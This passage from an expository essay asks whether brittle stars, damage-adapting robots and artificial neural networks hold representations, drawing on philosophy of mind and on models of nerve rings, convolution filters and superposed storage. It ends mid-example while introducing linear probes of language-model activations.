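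### Why the model doesn't quite fit a brittle star

*Ophiocoma wendtii*, the brittle star that finds dark bars, may not use the same mechanism. Its five nerves and ring are similar, but adding up arrows is a poor way to find the balanced pattern that the animal found.

Suppose that light sensors cover the body evenly and that each responds in proportion to the light. In the 50-degree pattern, the black middle extends 12.5 degrees to each side, and the white strips continue to 25 degrees. Their pulls on the summed arrow are opposite and proportional to

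black: 2 × sin 12.5° ≈ 0.433

white: 2 × (sin 25° − sin 12.5°) ≈ 0.412.

The white strips therefore cancel about 95 percent of the effect of the black middle, and what remains could easily get lost in noise.

The model urchin gets around this because it has no receptors between its five bands. It detects the 69-degree pattern when the dark middle faces one of these gaps and each of the white flanks faces a band. The arrows for the two flanks then add up to one that points at the dark middle, so the model urchin reaches the dark by heading for the light on both sides of it. When it came close to a plain black bar, it sometimes turned away.

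Li and colleagues mention that reversing the arrow would make the model move away from light. But a reversed model would presumably move away from the balanced pattern too, whereas *O. wendtii* heads for both the pattern and the plain bar. The original model predicts that urchins will hardly see a black bar with white flanks, even one 69 degrees wide, but *O. wendtii* found a similar pattern at 50 degrees.

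So a brittle star probably needs a different rule. For instance, the signal from the darkest direction might suppress all the others, instead of the nerves averaging them. That would still give the ring, or the five nerves together, an activity profile that depends on where the dark object is. But what the profile is about depends on the details of the rule, because a state that arises from bright flanks may be a poor sign of a dark object in surroundings where the two don't occur together.

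### Water tanks that leak

Another model leaves out vision and explains how five arms could settle on one direction. It starts from experiments on a green brittle star, *Ophiarachna incrassata*, in which biologists cut the nerve ring in various places:

- After one cut, the animals tended to walk away from the cut.
- After two cuts that separated two arms from the other three, the two groups often pulled in opposite directions.
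- After five cuts, one between each pair of neighbours, the animals did not walk. If an irritant touched one arm, only that arm reacted.
- After two cuts that isolated a single arm, an irritant on one of the other four made those four carry the animal away, while the isolated arm did not help.

Kano, Kanauchi and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Control Mechanism for Determination of Moving Direction in Brittle Stars*, explain these results by comparing the ring to five water tanks, one per arm, with tubes between neighbours. The animal moves toward the arms whose tanks are fullest. If aᵢ is the water level of arm *i*, then

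τ × (rate of change of aᵢ) = (target levelᵢ − aᵢ) + D × (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ₊₁ − 2aᵢ).

The first bracket moves each level toward its own target. An attractive stimulus raises that target, and an unpleasant one lowers it. The second bracket lets water flow between neighbours, more easily when D is larger. A larger τ slows both processes. A cut in the ring is like a cut tube that leaks, so the neighbour's level on that side counts as zero.

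To see why the model moves away from a cut, set every target to 1 and, for easy numbers, D to 1 as well. (The simulations used 1,000.) If the cut lies between arms 1 and 5, the levels settle at

0.61, 0.83, 0.89, 0.83, 0.61.

The level is highest in arm 3, directly opposite the cut. An unpleasant stimulus also lowers the levels around it, so in this model a cut has much the same effect as an unpleasant stimulus, even though no such stimulus is present. A simpler explanation of the living animals' behavior is that the cut hurts and they move away from it. This wouldn't explain why the separated groups of arms pull in opposite directions, but the broken connection between them would.

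The simulated brittle star behaved much like the real ones in all four experiments, except that its isolated arms kept pushing against the ground while real ones looked relaxed. Clark and colleagues, who carried out most of the cuts, also found that signals can travel either way round the ring, as water can in the tubes. But Kano and colleagues don't know what the water level corresponds to in the animal's nerves. *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* cites older recordings suggesting that the ring simply relays activity from one radial nerve to another when light falls on the animal. That is compatible with the tanks, but it isn't evidence of a separate place where a direction is worked out.

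### A robot that loses an arm

Once a direction is set, the remaining arms still have to row toward it when others are missing. *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage* describes a robot with five short arms that can do this. A person chooses the direction with a joystick, and each arm follows the same rule. It makes small random movements and senses the force when it touches the ground. If the force would help move the robot in the chosen direction, the arm pushes harder. If not, it does nothing. When an arm has swung far enough, it lifts and swings back.

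To tell whether a force helps, each arm has a number *a*, the cosine of the angle between that arm and the chosen direction. When one arm leads, the numbers are:

| Arm | *a* |
|---|---|
| leading arm | 1 |
| the two arms beside it | 0.31 |
| the two rear arms | −0.81 |

Each arm multiplies a force from one side by its own number minus the number of its neighbour on that side, or by zero if the difference is negative. An arm beside the leading one therefore multiplies a force from behind by 0.31 − (−0.81) = 1.12 and a force from in front by zero. The rear arms multiply forces from both sides by zero, because neither has a neighbour with a lower number. This is why the robot can lose both rear arms and still row as before.

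The two front arms also row in time with each other, although no signal coordinates them. When one strikes the ground, the disc twists a little and presses the other arm against the ground, so that arm strikes too.

The team broke the robot's arms while it was moving, and it recovered within a few seconds. Its rules stayed the same, and nothing in it recorded the loss of an arm. It also moved much like living brittle stars whose arms the team had removed in seven different combinations. Even animals with a single shortened arm moved at more than half the speed of those with five.

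In the most revealing test, the team pinned a living brittle star to a small stage so that its arms could not reach the floor. The arms lost their coordination, which returned as soon as the team put the animal back on the ground. This happened with all three animals they tested. The robot's arms also moved at random when it sat on a stand. If the coordination depended only on a pattern stored in the nerves, we might expect the arms to keep rowing in the water, at least for a while.

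*Flexible Coordination of Flexible Limbs* (Kano, Kanauchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later robot with longer arms, each with seven joints. It could also move with only two arms or one, but this time the team had to adjust its settings for each body by trial and error. In the simulation, a feedback strength that suited bodies with shortened or missing arms made a body with five long arms thrash. By adjusting the settings, the engineers were effectively giving the controller information about the body. If a real brittle star needs a similar adjustment and makes it by itself, the setting it adjusts would be a candidate for a representation of its own body.

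### A robot with a model of itself

A robot can also recover from damage by working out what its body is like. *Resilient Machines* (2006), by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, describes one they built with four legs and eight motors. At first the robot has no information about how its parts fit together. It makes a random movement, records how its body tilts, and generates 15 simulated models of its body that might explain the result. It then searches for a movement for which the models' predictions differ most, since that movement will best show which models are wrong. After 16 rounds, it uses the most accurate model to search for a way of walking before it takes a step.

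When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and arrived at a model with a shorter leg and a new way of walking. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the robot misjudged its length by 2.2 centimetres on average. Versions of the program that chose test movements at random were off by 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres.

The robot's self-model is a very clear case of explicit representation. It is a distinct structure in memory, and a separate routine reads it to plan how to walk. It can be wrong by a measurable amount, and it often was wrong before the damage, when only 13 of 30 attempts found the right arrangement of limbs. The robot can also use the model to try out a movement without making it, which is a strong form of decoupling.

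The method takes a lot of time and computation, because each run needed roughly 250,000 simulations. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson think animals are unlikely to keep models as explicit as this one. They considered storing the self-model in a neural network, which they thought more biologically plausible, but checking whether such a model was right would have been harder.

Both robots recover from losing a limb, so an animal's recovery doesn't show that it represents its body. The way it recovers might tell you something. The four-legged robot has to stop and test itself, and its new model could help it with any task that depends on the length of its leg. The five-armed robot keeps pushing wherever pushing helps.

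### Letting a network find the solution

In the models so far, a researcher wrote the rules for the arms. In *Decentralized neural dynamics and sensory constraints shape brittle star locomotion*, Marzougui, Adriaens and Wyffels (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to move a brittle star in a physics simulator. The network was divided into parts that stand for the nerve clusters of the arms and communicate through a ring.

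After training, each part of the network produced its own rhythm, like an oscillator, and the connections through the ring kept the parts in step. Rowing with one arm in front emerged as the best gait for arms that have to feel their surroundings as well as move the body. This fits the finding that living brittle stars rarely lead with a numb arm.

We could look for representations in the trained network, since all its signals are available, but any we found would belong to the network and not necessarily to the brittle star. *The digital sphinx*, by Brunton, Abe and colleagues, gives a good reason for caution. They took a network based on the wiring of a worm's nervous system and trained another network to translate its activity into walking movements for a simulated fly. The fly walked convincingly, even though the wiring came from an animal without legs. A flexible enough learning process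 can produce plausible movement from almost any wiring, so we can't safely infer from the movement that the wiring is realistic.

### Four possible contents

The evidence for representation in the brittle star differs for each thing it might represent, so the table treats four possible contents separately. For each one, it shows whether there is a vehicle, a consumer, possible error and decoupling. The literature on these questions hardly discusses brittle stars, so the answers come from applying it to them. The table includes the four-legged robot for comparison.

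| Content | Vehicle | Consumer | Possible error | Decoupling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dark object is over there | almost certainly, location unknown | the arms | yes | not shown | probably represented, on the more liberal thresholds |
| dark places are shelter | no separate one known | none known | disputed | no | procedural at most |
| darkness now means food | something that training changed | whatever starts the animal walking | yes | partly | open |
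| this many arms remain | none known | none known | not without a vehicle | no | probably not represented |
| the four-legged robot's body has this shape | the self-model | the routine that plans how to walk | yes | yes | explicitly represented |

### Where the dark object is

The conclusion that there is a vehicle is based on the behavior of living animals. *O. wendtii* found a pattern that made its side of the arena no darker on average, so something inside the animals must have varied with the direction of the black part and reached the arms. Only the models suggest that this vehicle is a profile of activity in the ring.

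This state is less clearly about the *object*. In the water-tank model, anything attractive raises the levels on its side, and anything unpleasant lowers them. The levels would be highest toward a dark bar the animal was approaching, but they could look the same if it were fleeing an irritant on the opposite side. Such a state means something closer to "go this way" than to "there is something dark over there". It may also mix the two, as when a simple animal has a single state for "food-to-eat".

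One experiment could separate these interpretations. Wakita (2019) notes that the ring has a cluster of nerve cells at the base of each arm, and these clusters would be a sensible place to record. An experimenter could show the animal a dark bar, then put a mild irritant on the same side so that it walks away. If the activity still depends on the bar's position, it is about the bar, or at least the darkness, but if it depends on the direction of walking, it is more like a command. The experimenter could also stimulate one cluster directly to see whether the animal walks as though the bar had moved.

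A brittle star could make two kinds of mistake. It might set off in the wrong direction, as it presumably would if someone shaded the sensors on one arm. Or it might go to something dark that isn't shelter, such as a bar printed on the wall of an arena. The second counts as an error on Millikan's account if the animal approaches dark things because they have provided shelter. If the animal's internal state represents only darkness, it has seen the bar correctly, even though the bar offers no shelter.

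The brittle stars' straight paths are not evidence of memory, and even removing the bar from a walking animal's view would prove little. When the summed arrow in the urchin model is too short to follow, the model urchin keeps moving in nearly the same direction as its last step. A better test would be to show the bar to an animal at rest, replace it with plain grey and hold the animal still for a minute. If the animal then walked to where the bar had been, some state must have persisted after the bar was gone.

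These animals might also fail Burge's stricter test. All the bars in the arena were at the same distance, so the results don't show whether a brittle star can distinguish a small dark object nearby from a large one further away.

### Dark places are shelter

The brittle star seems to be in a similar position to the wired robot described at the beginning. Living brittle stars clearly prefer the dark, but no experiment has found a separate state that represents the fact that dark places are safe.

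The models show how simple a mechanism for seeking or avoiding light might be. To make the urchin model avoid light, you only have to reverse the direction it moves along its arrow. In the water-tank model, you would choose whether darkness raises or lowers the level in a tank. Either choice is fixed in how the system works, and the system does not read it as a fact about the world.

The brittle star may still meet the conditions for procedural representation. Its ancestors presumably survived because they hid in dark places, so it plausibly has the required history, and its visual states are reasonable candidates for having content. We don't know whether a single structure produces the whole range of responses, or whether the animal has a state that registers a need for shelter. *O. wendtii* chooses the shaded half of a tank even at night, when it can't find the bar. It could have one preference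 for the dark and need sharper vision to find the bar, or it could have two reactions that developed separately.

We could train brittle stars to avoid the dark half of a tank by always putting an irritant there, then test them with a dark bar on a wall. If they avoided the bar too, without any training on bars, the two responses would probably have a common cause. If they still headed for it, the case for two separate reactions would be stronger. It would also help to find a nerve or a chemical signal that reversed both preferences at once. Its state would work rather like the switch that crosses the wired robot's wires, and if other behaviour depended on that state too, we might reasonably call it an explicit representation.

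None of this would persuade Ramsey or Rouse, who could still say that a preference for the dark can be unsuitable but not false.

### Darkness now means food

The biologist Chris Reid told The Transmitter that researchers long thought only complex nervous systems could learn associations. Even if brittle stars can learn to associate darkness with food, they might not represent that food comes in the dark. Learning might only have strengthened the connection between darkness and walking, without producing anything that stands for food.

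None of these models covers the learning, so the evidence here comes entirely from living animals. The trained animals often came out when no food was on its way, which looks like a mistake. A state inside them was guiding their behaviour while the food was absent, but we don't know whether the same state can also guide other behaviour.

A good test for representation would be to change the value of the food. After training, experimenters would give the animals shrimp with the lights on, followed by an irritant, until the animals refused to eat it. They would then dim the lights. If the animals stay behind their filters the first time this happens, they have probably combined "darkness means shrimp" with "shrimp is bad". This would suggest that darkness activates some state that stands for the shrimp, or at least for its value. If the animals come out as usual and then refuse the food, darkness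 probably just triggers walking. The experiment would need a second group that received shrimp and the irritant at separate times, in case the irritant alone made the animals more timid.

Finding out where the change is would be just as useful. It might occur separately in each arm, in the nerve ring, or across both. Biologists could train intact animals and then cut the ring on both sides of one arm. If the isolated arm still became active when the lights went down, while isolated arms from untrained animals did not, it would contain at least part of what the animal had learned. They could also shade one arm during training and test another. If the second arm responded equally well, the learning probably wouldn't be specific to the shaded arm.

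Even locating the change precisely wouldn't prove that it is a representation, because a stronger connection between two nerve cells has a location too. We would also need to show that the animal can use the change for more than one purpose, or that altering it affects what the animal expects but not how it responds to darkness in general.

### How many arms remain

A brittle star that is missing two of its five arms walks differently depending on which two are gone. If they were neighbours, it rows with one arm in front as usual. If they were not, it reverses the pattern, pulling with the two arms that are still side by side and dragging the third behind. An observer might conclude that the animal keeps track of which arms it has.

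The five-armed robot shows how the remaining arms can take up suitable roles without any record of the missing ones. It doesn't explain why the animal turns its pattern around, because a person chose the robot's direction, and it is evidence only of what is possible. The pinned animals also support the conclusion that no such record is needed, since their arms lost their coordination away from the ground. But an animal might have a model of its body and use it only when its arms can feel something. People also walk badly when their feet are numb, even though they know how many legs they have.

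Experiments with an anaesthetic suggest that brittle stars respond to the condition of their arms. *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* describes a test in which the middle of one arm was numbed in each of three animals. The numbed arm never led in two of them and led only 5.6 percent of the time in the other, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. In a separate test, four arms were numbed. The remaining arm led more than 85 percent of the time in two of three animals, but only a third of the time in the other.

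So something in the animal depends on which arms are working, but it need not be a count, or even a record of which arms are missing. If each arm's sensations raise its chance of leading, a numb arm will rarely lead because it contributes no signal. In the water-tank model, a numb arm would correspond to a low level in one tank. The level could be equally low if the arm were missing or near something unpleasant, and the rest of the system would respond the same way in all three cases.

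Biologists could test whether a brittle star stores a record of its body by giving it false signals. After it loses an arm, they could stimulate the cut end of the arm's nerve in the rhythm of a healthy arm. If the other arms immediately made room for the missing one and rowed as if there were five, the animal would have been relying on signals from moment to moment. If they kept to the four-arm pattern and changed it only after a while, something in the animal would have stored the loss. The next step would be to find what had stored it and change it in an intact animal. If that animal began to row as if it had four arms, with all five attached, it would be making a mistake about its own body.

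## Where content could sit in an artificial neural network

An artificial neural network is much easier to examine than a brittle star, because you can stop it at any step, read every number in it, change one number and run it again. But you could have a complete list of the numbers and still not know what any of them represents, or whether it represents anything.

A network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a value of its own, its *activation*. Content could therefore sit in three places:

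- the activations, which change with every input;
- the weights, which training sets and which then usually stay the same;
- the architecture, which the designer chooses before training, including how many units there are, which ones connect, and what they do with their inputs.

Activations are the best candidates for explicit representation. Poldrack describes a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, in which some units respond most strongly to dog faces and others to floppy ears or furry legs. Each unit's activation is a distinct state that could have had a different value, and the next layer takes it as input.

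The network's final answer can also be wrong. Someone can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, and the network will classify it as a gibbon. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the answer might mean "gibbon or doctored panda". Poldrack replies that the answer is an error because we know that engineers trained the network to classify the object in the picture.

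This reply works less well for a unit in the middle of the network. Training compares the network's final answer with the correct one, but it doesn't check the floppy-ear unit against actual ears. If that unit can misrepresent ears, it must be because of how later layers use it.

The architecture is more like the wires in the wired robot. It affects everything the network does, but it doesn't vary with the input, and no unit takes it as input. Any content it has would be procedural. Spitzer counts the architectures of neural networks among tacit representations, while a sceptic would regard them as mere wiring without content.

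### Program, knowledge or memory?

It is harder to say whether the weights hold data, like a memory, or are closer to fixed machinery, like a program that simply runs. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* calls them a network's "only form of memory". *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who says that people usually regard the weights as the system's knowledge, but also compares them to the program in an ordinary computer.

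Both descriptions fit, but at different times. After training, the weights work like the robot's wires, since new inputs pass through without changing them. During training, examples change the weights and leave a trace in them, as in a memory. But the usual training procedure is not part of the network, and it adjusts each weight by calculating whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the network's errors, not by checking the weight as a claim against the evidence.

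Only the software that runs a neural network reads the file containing its weights, as with Cummins's CHESS, so being in a file doesn't show that the weights are stored data for the network. The file explicitly represents the strength of each connection, which is information about the network rather than about pandas.

Another difficulty is saying when the weights acquire content. Training often starts from random weights, and Clark doubts that those represent anything. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) asks when a network starts to represent the patterns it is learning, and whether it represents them better as it gets more accurate. On an account based on history, weights could begin to have content once training has kept or changed them because of their effect on errors. This allows for a gradual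 start, but doesn't settle what any particular weight is about.

### Nine weights for a whole image

One common design shows how a network's architecture can embody an assumption that its weights do not contain. Take a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. A *filter* is a small grid of weights that the network applies to one patch of the image at a time. For example, this filter responds to vertical edges:

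| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The network multiplies each pixel in a 3 × 3 patch by the filter's weight in the same position and adds up the results. The total is 3 if the left column is black and the right column is white, and 0 if the whole patch is the same shade. The network then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation, which engineers call *convolution*. The filter fits in 28 − 3 + 1 = 26 positions across and 26 down, so there are 26 × 26 = 676 outputs.

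A designer could instead connect every pixel to every output, with a separate weight for each connection. That would take

28 × 28 × 676 = 529,984

weights. There is also an intermediate design, in which each output receives only its own patch but has its own nine weights.

| Design | Number of weights | Assumption built in |
|---|---|---|
| every pixel connects to every output | 529,984 | neither of those below |
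| each output has its own patch and its own weights | 6,084 | pixels that are close together belong together |
| all outputs use the same nine weights | 9 | the same, and a pattern matters equally wherever it appears |

Poldrack calls such assumptions *inductive biases* and thinks they explain how networks learn from a limited number of examples. A lookup table with a line for every possible image would be unworkable, because even for images this small, with 256 shades of grey, it would need 256⁷⁸⁴ lines, a number with 1,889 digits. Real images are a tiny fraction of the possible images because the physical world is highly structured. For instance, what happens at one point mostly depends on what is nearby, so it makes sense to look at small patches.

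The assumption that a pattern matters equally wherever it appears lies in the arrangement by which all 676 outputs use the same nine weights. No state of the network stands for this assumption. The activations change from image to image while the assumption stays the same. You could also replace the nine weights with nine others that detect horizontal edges, and the network would still treat every part of the image alike.

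The assumption can also be bad. Suppose that every image comes from a security camera that prints the time in the bottom corner. Edges there are parts of digits, but the filter responds to them the same way as to the edges of a person. Later layers can learn to ignore that corner, because they receive each output separately, but the filter itself can't respond differently there. One can dispute whether the filter's design is then *mistaken* about the corner or merely unsuitable, just as with the wired robot and dark places.

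This design meets some of the conditions for procedural representation. One structure produces the whole range of responses, and engineers chose it because they expected it to work. But the network has no state that registers a need, so it fails the strongest version of the account, as the wired robot did before it got its damp sensor. The training objective could be treated as a substitute for a need, but unlike hunger, it isn't a state that turns on and off in the finished network.

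### Two networks with the same outputs

Davies's test, which he developed from Evans's example, is whether a range of responses has a common cause. It works well here. Suppose the network with nine shared weights is called Shared, and a second network, Copied, connects every pixel to every output. Each output in Copied has 784 weights, with nine set to the values in the filter and the other 775 set to zero. The two networks give the same outputs for every possible image, so no one could tell them apart by showing them pictures.

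But you can tell Shared and Copied apart by changing a weight. If you change the top right weight of the filter in Shared from 1 to 0, the response to a vertical edge falls from 3 to 2 everywhere in the image. If you change the corresponding weight for one output in Copied, the response falls in that place, and the other 675 outputs stay the same.

The two networks also behave differently after further training. Suppose you teach both to respond to a diagonal line, but show them one only in the top left corner. Shared will then respond to diagonal lines anywhere, while Copied will respond to them only in that corner, because the training doesn't change its weights for other places.

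By this test, Shared embodies the general rule that the pattern counts equally everywhere, whereas Copied embodies 676 separate rules that happen to agree. The two networks really do work differently, even though neither contains a statement of the rule. But as with the rubber band, passing the test shows only which rule a structure embodies, not that it represents the rule.

The answer can be less clear for real hardware. A chip might contain 676 physical copies of the filter and a training circuit that always changes them together. Damage to one copy would affect only one place, as in Copied, but learning would carry over to the whole image, as in Shared. The common cause would be in the process that keeps the copies equal. A brain would presumably have to do something like this if it used the same filter across the whole visual field, because it can't slide a single set of connections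 over the retina.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that some features of large language models meet his conditions. The Shared example suggests that the answer depends on the network, because a single design change can determine whether a rule has a common cause.

### Seventeen facts in the same connections

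In Shared, one set of weights detects one pattern in many places. In most trained networks, a single set of weights also helps with many unrelated things. Philosophers call this *superposed* storage, and it was the basis of a 1990 argument that people might not have beliefs.

William Ramsey, who later criticised tacit representation, and his colleagues trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" were true. They encoded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. This network, which they called Network A, learned 16 sentences. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among them.

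To see how the storage overlaps, count the numbers that training can adjust. There are 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 weights, and each of the five hidden and output units also adds a constant called a *bias*, which makes 73 numbers. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight ones, and the zeros contribute nothing, so judging that sentence uses

8 × 4 + 4 + 5 = 41

of the 73 numbers. The code for "Cats have fur" shares six of those ones, so 33 of the same 41 numbers help to judge that sentence too. You can't point to a part of the network that stores the fact about dogs.

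Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the fact about fish. In an older kind of model, where each fact has its own node in a diagram, adding this fact would have added just one node.

They thought that this was incompatible with our ordinary idea of belief. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the fridge without forgetting anything else. One belief can also cause an action while another plays no part in it. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He then hears the butler claim to have spent the night at the hotel and come back on that train. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we normally assume there is a fact about which one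 did. In Network A, nearly everything takes part in every answer, so it seems to make no sense to ask which belief was responsible. They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that it does work like that.

This is an argument against separate vehicles for separate facts, and so against explicit representation in the weights, but the weights may still carry content. Ramsey and colleagues themselves describe Network A as storing information about all 16 sentences together.

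One of the replies they considered was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation that the sentence produces in the four hidden units. They answered that people keep beliefs they aren't using, even while asleep, but a network has that pattern only while it is processing the sentence. This seems right about lasting beliefs, but the pattern could still explicitly represent something while it lasts, as the lookup robot's sensor readings might.

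Another reply was that the belief is the network's *disposition* to produce that pattern. A disposition does last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that the dispositions for different sentences all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

They also admitted that a network might store facts separately in some way that nobody had noticed, and that finding this would seriously damage their argument. Suppose you want to change one fact alone, by slightly lowering Network A's output for "Dogs have fur" while keeping its other 15 answers the same. For small changes, this amounts to 16 equations with 73 unknowns, which will usually have many solutions. So the facts may be separable by calculation even though they share almost all of their weights. But unlike crossing out a line in a table, this would slightly change many weights at once, and it might also change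 the answer to a sentence that the network never saw in training.

### Which belief did it?

Clark replied that we can identify the beliefs that cause an action without finding a separate part of the network for each. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich reports Clark's proposal that a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called without believing there was a crash, but would have called even without believing that cats have fur. We can apply this test however messily the network stores the beliefs.

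Stich objects that the proposal fails when a backup belief could lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relies on his belief about the train, but without it he would have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. His belief about the train caused his inference, even though he would have drawn the conclusion without it.

One could repair the test by removing the belief about the train while preventing the belief about the hotel from taking over. This requires controlling the two beliefs separately, which superposed storage makes difficult, so the repair works only if the problem is already partly solved.

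Clark also denied that our ordinary idea of belief requires much of a person's internal workings. On his view, having a concept means having a collection of skills that need not share a mechanism, so a person could fail Davies's test and still have the concept. But he required that anyone who has a concept be able to recognise their own mistakes in using it and to have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich thinks these requirements are too strong, because they seem to imply that his cat has no beliefs.

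### Smaller than a concept

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) proposes that the numbers in these networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On this view, the network's content is real but doesn't come in units like "dog" or "fur". Stich describes an example in which a network uses different patterns to represent coffee in different situations.

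Smolensky compared descriptions in terms of ordinary concepts to classical mechanics, which is approximately right about large objects although quantum mechanics is more accurate. He denied that networks are just another way to run ordinary symbolic programs, but he didn't want to abandon concepts altogether. Stich responded in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky's project succeeded, its consequences could be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested.

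The comparison helps answer whether a network can have content without symbols for familiar concepts, but it does less to explain why the finer features count as content at all. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1991) points out that a falling stone also follows the equations of motion without representing them. Smolensky's answer was that a cognitive system, unlike a river or a thermostat, pursues many goals under a wide range of conditions. De Sousa replies that complexity is irrelevant, since a more complicated thermostat would still only serve its owner's purposes. He thinks a system has representations of its own only if evolution gave it the relevant functions.

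If that is right, the networks that engineers train have no representations of their own, however well they recognise dogs. But de Sousa concedes in a note that if a machine had to discover its own categories, guided only by some very general values, those categories would be its own. Someone who accepts this could ask why a history of learning should count for categories and not for anything else. Shea accepts both learning and design as sources of function, which seems more consistent.

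Gary Hatfield, another philosopher, argues in *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing* that we can explain networks in terms of rules and representations without supposing that they contain symbols. On his view, a state can stand for something because of its function in the system, even if it isn't a word in an inner language. Similarly, a rule can describe how the network gets from one such state to the next without being written anywhere in the network.

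*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view among neural network researchers that a theory with tidy rules covers only an idealised part of what a network does. The network behaves roughly as the theory predicts, but not because it knows the theory, even tacitly. De Sousa gives cycling as a human example. To stay upright, a cyclist should steer so that the curve of their path is proportional to their imbalance divided by the square of their speed. Cyclists do this well enough, but hardly any could use the rule if you told it to them.

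These two views can both be right about different networks. Shared gives its outputs because of a single arrangement that embodies the rule, which is the kind of case Hatfield needs, while Copied only fits the rule. We can't assume that a network embodies the simplest rule that describes its behaviour, but we can't rule it out just because the network has no symbols.

### What the sensors no longer show

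A measure of how much a system represents would help with cases like these. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose one. They count the information that a system's internal states share with its environment beyond what its sensors show at the time:

R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | M, S).

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the internal state, and S is the state of the sensors. The first term is your uncertainty about the environment when you can see only the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains when you can also see the internal state. Marstaller and colleagues subtract what the sensors show to avoid counting a digital camera as representing a scene, since its internal states match the scene only because they copy what its chip receives.

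For example, take the lookup robot that goes back to a dark box after the lamp goes out. If the box was equally likely to be on the left or the right, the sensors leave 1 bit of uncertainty, because they read "dark" either way. The robot's record of the side removes it:

R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the lamp is on and the wired robot's sensors show exactly which side is darker, the sensors leave no uncertainty about where the box is, so R = 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Muddy sensors would leave some uncertainty, but the signal to the wheels depends only on the sensors, so it couldn't remove any of it. The two terms would be equal, so R would still be 0.

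Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agents had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so small and large blocks could often produce the same reading. An agent had to compare readings from different moments to do well. Some agents had neural networks and others had networks of logic gates. The team ran evolution 200 times for each type of agent, with 10,000 generations per run.

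The average score rose in both kinds of network as they got better at the task. Among the final logic-gate networks, those with higher scores tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. There was no significant correlation among the neural networks, although the best of them made the right choice in 77 of 80 trials. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that memories were harder to form in the neural networks. The lack of correlation is also a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of how useful a system's internal states are.

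The formula also gives some odd results:

| Internal state | What it is supposed to be about | R |
|---|---|---|
| the robot's record, after the lamp goes out | where the box is | 1 bit |
| the same record, but wrong one time in ten | where the box is | 0.53 bits |
| the same record, but always the wrong way round | where the box is | 1 bit |
| a unit that depends only on the current image | whether the image shows a cat | 0 bits |
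| the weights after training | what cats look like | 0 bits |
| the shared use of a filter | patterns matter equally everywhere | 0 bits |

The third row shows that R measures how closely a state tracks the environment, not what the state means. A record that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because you can reverse it. R also doesn't depend on whether the system uses the state. If the robot recorded the side of the box in memory that nothing read, R would still be 1 bit.

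The fourth row conflicts with Poldrack's view that activations in an image-recognition network are representations. An activation that depends only on the current sensor image can't add any information to that image. It may make the information that a cat is present much easier to use, but R doesn't measure ease of use. A slow network can also change the score, because a moving scene may have changed by the time a signal reaches a deep layer. The signal then carries information about an earlier scene that the sensors no longer show. The evolved networks scored higher for the environment two steps earlier than for the present one. Marstaller and colleagues interpret this as memory, but a slow reflex could have some of the same effect.

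The last two rows are zero for the same reason that ordinary mutual information was zero for the wired robot's wiring. The score can't be greater than the uncertainty about the internal state:

I(E; M | S) ≤ H(M | S).

That uncertainty is zero for a fixed architecture, for weights that have stopped changing, and for the lookup robot's table. The environment has no uncertainty to remove either. If shelter is always dark, E has only one value, so nothing can carry information about it.

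So a score of zero is not evidence that an architecture represents nothing. The measure applies only to passing states. This fits Marstaller and colleagues' conclusion that evolution produces the *capacity* to represent, while the representations form during an agent's lifetime. But they chose a definition of representation that excludes evolved wiring, so their experiment couldn't have shown otherwise.

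As with the robots built for different trays, the weights could score above zero if you compared many networks that learned in different worlds. But that score would describe the group of networks, not how any one of them uses its weights. To find that out, you have to change the weights of a single network and see which of its responses change, as with the filter.

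## What experiments on language models show

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They have billions of weights, too many to test one at a time, so researchers usually start with the activations. They try to find out what information they can read from a pattern of activations, and then whether the network uses it.

### Reading activations with a probe

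A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information off a network's activations. Yetman gives the example of a translation network that receives sentences in English or French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language, you feed the network many sentences, record that layer's activations for each one, and train the probe to guess the language from the activations.

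The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose that the layer has only two units, that training gives the probe weights of 2 and 1, and that it guesses "French" when the total is positive. If a sentence produces activations of 1 and −3, the total is

2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1,

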